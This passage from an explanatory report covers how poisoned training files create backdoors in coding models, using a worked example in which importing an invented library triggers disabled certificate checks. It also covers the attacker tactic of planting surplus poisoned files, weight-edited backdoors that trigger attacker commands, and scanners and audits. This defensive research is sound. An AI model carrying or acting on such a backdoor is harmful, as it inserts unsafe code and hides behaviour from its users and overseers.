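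Suppose 250 files are enough to create a backdoor, and two malicious accounts have each planted 250. Removing either account's files leaves the backdoor working, so each account appears harmless when tested alone. The malware campaigns on GitHub used little more than one repository per account, which would make testing accounts one at a time almost useless. An investigator should first group accounts that seem related, then test each group as a whole.

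### A worked example

Suppose a coding assistant keeps turning off certificate checks in programs that import a library called *heronclient*. The library is invented, as are the numbers in this example unless a source is named.

The developer first measures the behaviour with web search off. The model turns off the check in 70 of 100 programs that import *heronclient* and in 4 of 100 that use a different library, so the import is a likely trigger.

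Next, the developer searches the corpus for files with both the import and the unsafe setting. Of 1,500 files that import the library, 360 (24%) turn off the check. For comparison, about a tenth of the files that called a common web function did the same in the data that Yan and colleagues used, so about 150 such files would have been normal.

The developer then groups the 360 files by repository and account. Of these, 110 come from old repositories with nothing obvious in common. The other 250 are in 50 repositories belonging to 48 accounts created in the same month. Without those 250 files, the share that turns off the check falls to about 9%, which is normal.

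This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack. A programming course could produce it if 48 students opened accounts and copied the same bad example. The developer can remove the files either way, since they have the same effect on the model. The motive matters more in deciding whether to warn other developers and look for more poisoned files from the same source.

Removal should cover more than the 250 matching files. The same accounts may have published files that omit part of the payload, or README files that recommend the unsafe setting in plain English, like the declarations that worked so well for Hu and colleagues. The developer should drop all 50 repositories and everything else from the 48 accounts, then check the near-duplicates that the pipeline discarded and any other accounts they came from.

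Before starting an expensive repair, the developer can briefly train two copies of a saved checkpoint (the model's parameters at one point in training), one with the suspect files and one without. If only the first copy picks up the behaviour, the files can cause it. If neither does, the result is less informative, because the run may have been too short for the model to learn the behaviour.

Each step depends on records that the developer must have kept from the start.

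| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour | Model version, prompts and generation settings |
| Search the corpus | The exact text used in training and a searchable index of it |
| Group the files | Repository, account, commit and collection date of each file |
| Remove them | Content identifiers of the original files, near-duplicate groups, and the sources of any datasets from other developers |
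| Test and repair | Saved checkpoints, the order of the training data and all post-training data |

The account is the easiest of these to lose. A file's content identifier doesn't include the account, and GitHub may have deleted the repository by the time anyone investigates. A developer who keeps only the cleaned text could find the 360 files but not the 48 accounts.

### Retraining or a smaller repair

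Retraining without the poison is the most thorough repair, but it works only if the developer has found nearly all of it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites experiments in which even a simple attack's backdoor remained after researchers removed a random half of the poisoned data and retrained. Schoepf (2024) also says in *Potion* that retraining on the remaining poison puts the trigger back.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. To get down to 100, an investigator has to find 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker planted 250, 90% if they planted 1,000, and 96% if they planted 2,500. An attacker can therefore make the model much harder to clean, with little extra effort, by planting more documents than necessary.

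Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is worthwhile only when the poison arrived late, for example with a dataset added in the final phase. If 250 poisoned files are spread at random through the training data, the model processes the first of them after about 0.4% of training on average, and a checkpoint from before then is hardly better than starting again.

The repair that takes the least computation is to fine-tune the model on correct examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 2,000 against their German backdoor. For a model like Seed-Coder, trained on 6 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about one three-millionth of the computation of retraining. The developer in the worked example knows the payload, so they could easily write the correct examples.

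Those examples should include the *heronclient* import, because clean examples without the trigger could strengthen the backdoor, as they did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The developer should then test variations of the trigger and test again after any later training.

Fine-tuning could leave part of the backdoor in place. *Delta-Influence* cites evidence that existing unlearning methods fail to remove poison even when the defender has every poisoned example, and that only retraining without those examples works. *Potion* proposes a method for unlearning a trigger when the defender has only some of the poisoned examples, which is more realistic.

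If the payload were a single unsafe setting, the developer could reasonably block the call in the product immediately, fine-tune the current model, and leave the files out of the next one, since developers regularly train new models anyway. If the payload were a command that gave an attacker control of users' machines, withdrawing the model until the developer had retrained it would be easier to justify.

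### Datasets and models from other people

Many companies download a model instead of pretraining one, fine-tune it on someone else's dataset and use the result as a coding agent. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), draws attention to this route for attacks on post-training. It covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints that can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

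Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints need different audits. A company that downloads a dataset can search it, group its files by source, and compare models trained with and without the suspicious parts. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that the company can estimate how much each example influenced the model. A company that downloads a poisoned checkpoint may have no training files to examine.

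Some backdoors don't come from training files. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to the model itself, without retraining. The agent then executes the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Searching the original corpus could not explain this behaviour. Checking the model against a hash from its original publisher would reveal the change if someone else had made it later, but not if the publisher had made it.

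Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model is also quick. Mada needed only one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours for each of the five models in the demonstration. The models inserted the payload every time they edited a file from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They behaved normally on every other task in the test, so an ordinary check of a downloaded model's abilities would have missed the backdoor.

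Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in the model, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for them. According to The Hacker News (2026), a trigger makes a poisoned model focus on the trigger and makes its output much less random. Poisoned models also tend to output memorised poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger. Approximate versions of a trigger can also activate the backdoor.

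The leaked examples could be very useful for tracing, because a developer who got a model to repeat part of a poisoned file could search the corpus for it without waiting for a user to come across the trigger. But Microsoft designed the scanner for model poisoning, and a model may memorise a few hundred files spread through a pretraining corpus much less strongly than examples used in deliberate fine-tuning.

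The scanner needs the model's parameters, so it can't check a model that is available only through a company's servers. According to AI News, it detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, so the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. Customers without access to the parameters can examine only the model's output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* does this, and tests its method on models fine-tuned with the CodeBreaker datasets. As its title indicates, it looks for vulnerable code, so a payload such as a preference for one company's library would be outside its scope.

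### Who is able to look

Anyone with enough storage can carry out the first steps of the worked example on an open corpus. The OLMoTrace developers have released the core of their software, which can work for any model whose full training data is available. Outsiders can also use the "Am I in The Stack" page to check whether a suspect account's repositories are in BigCode's corpus, but it is a poor way to discover suspects.

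Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so only their own staff, or people they invite, can trace an output to its source. A user can report that a closed model keeps writing an unsafe call but can't find out whether 250 training files or 250,000 caused this. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to confirm that their files were included, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting a poisoning campaign and warning the developer.

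Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the provider, the model, the types of data and the overall size of the training data. Providers also use it to link to earlier versions of the summary. The Commission's accompanying *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline".

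The template is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A summary that follows it would be of almost no use for finding poisoned files. If the summary named GitHub as a source, an investigator would still have hundreds of millions of repositories to consider and no way to tell which files the developer had kept.

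If researchers discovered planted files in a public dataset, training-data summaries that named the dataset and its version would show which models might be affected. The developers of those models would still have to search their own training files, because a summary can't show whether the planted files survived filtering.
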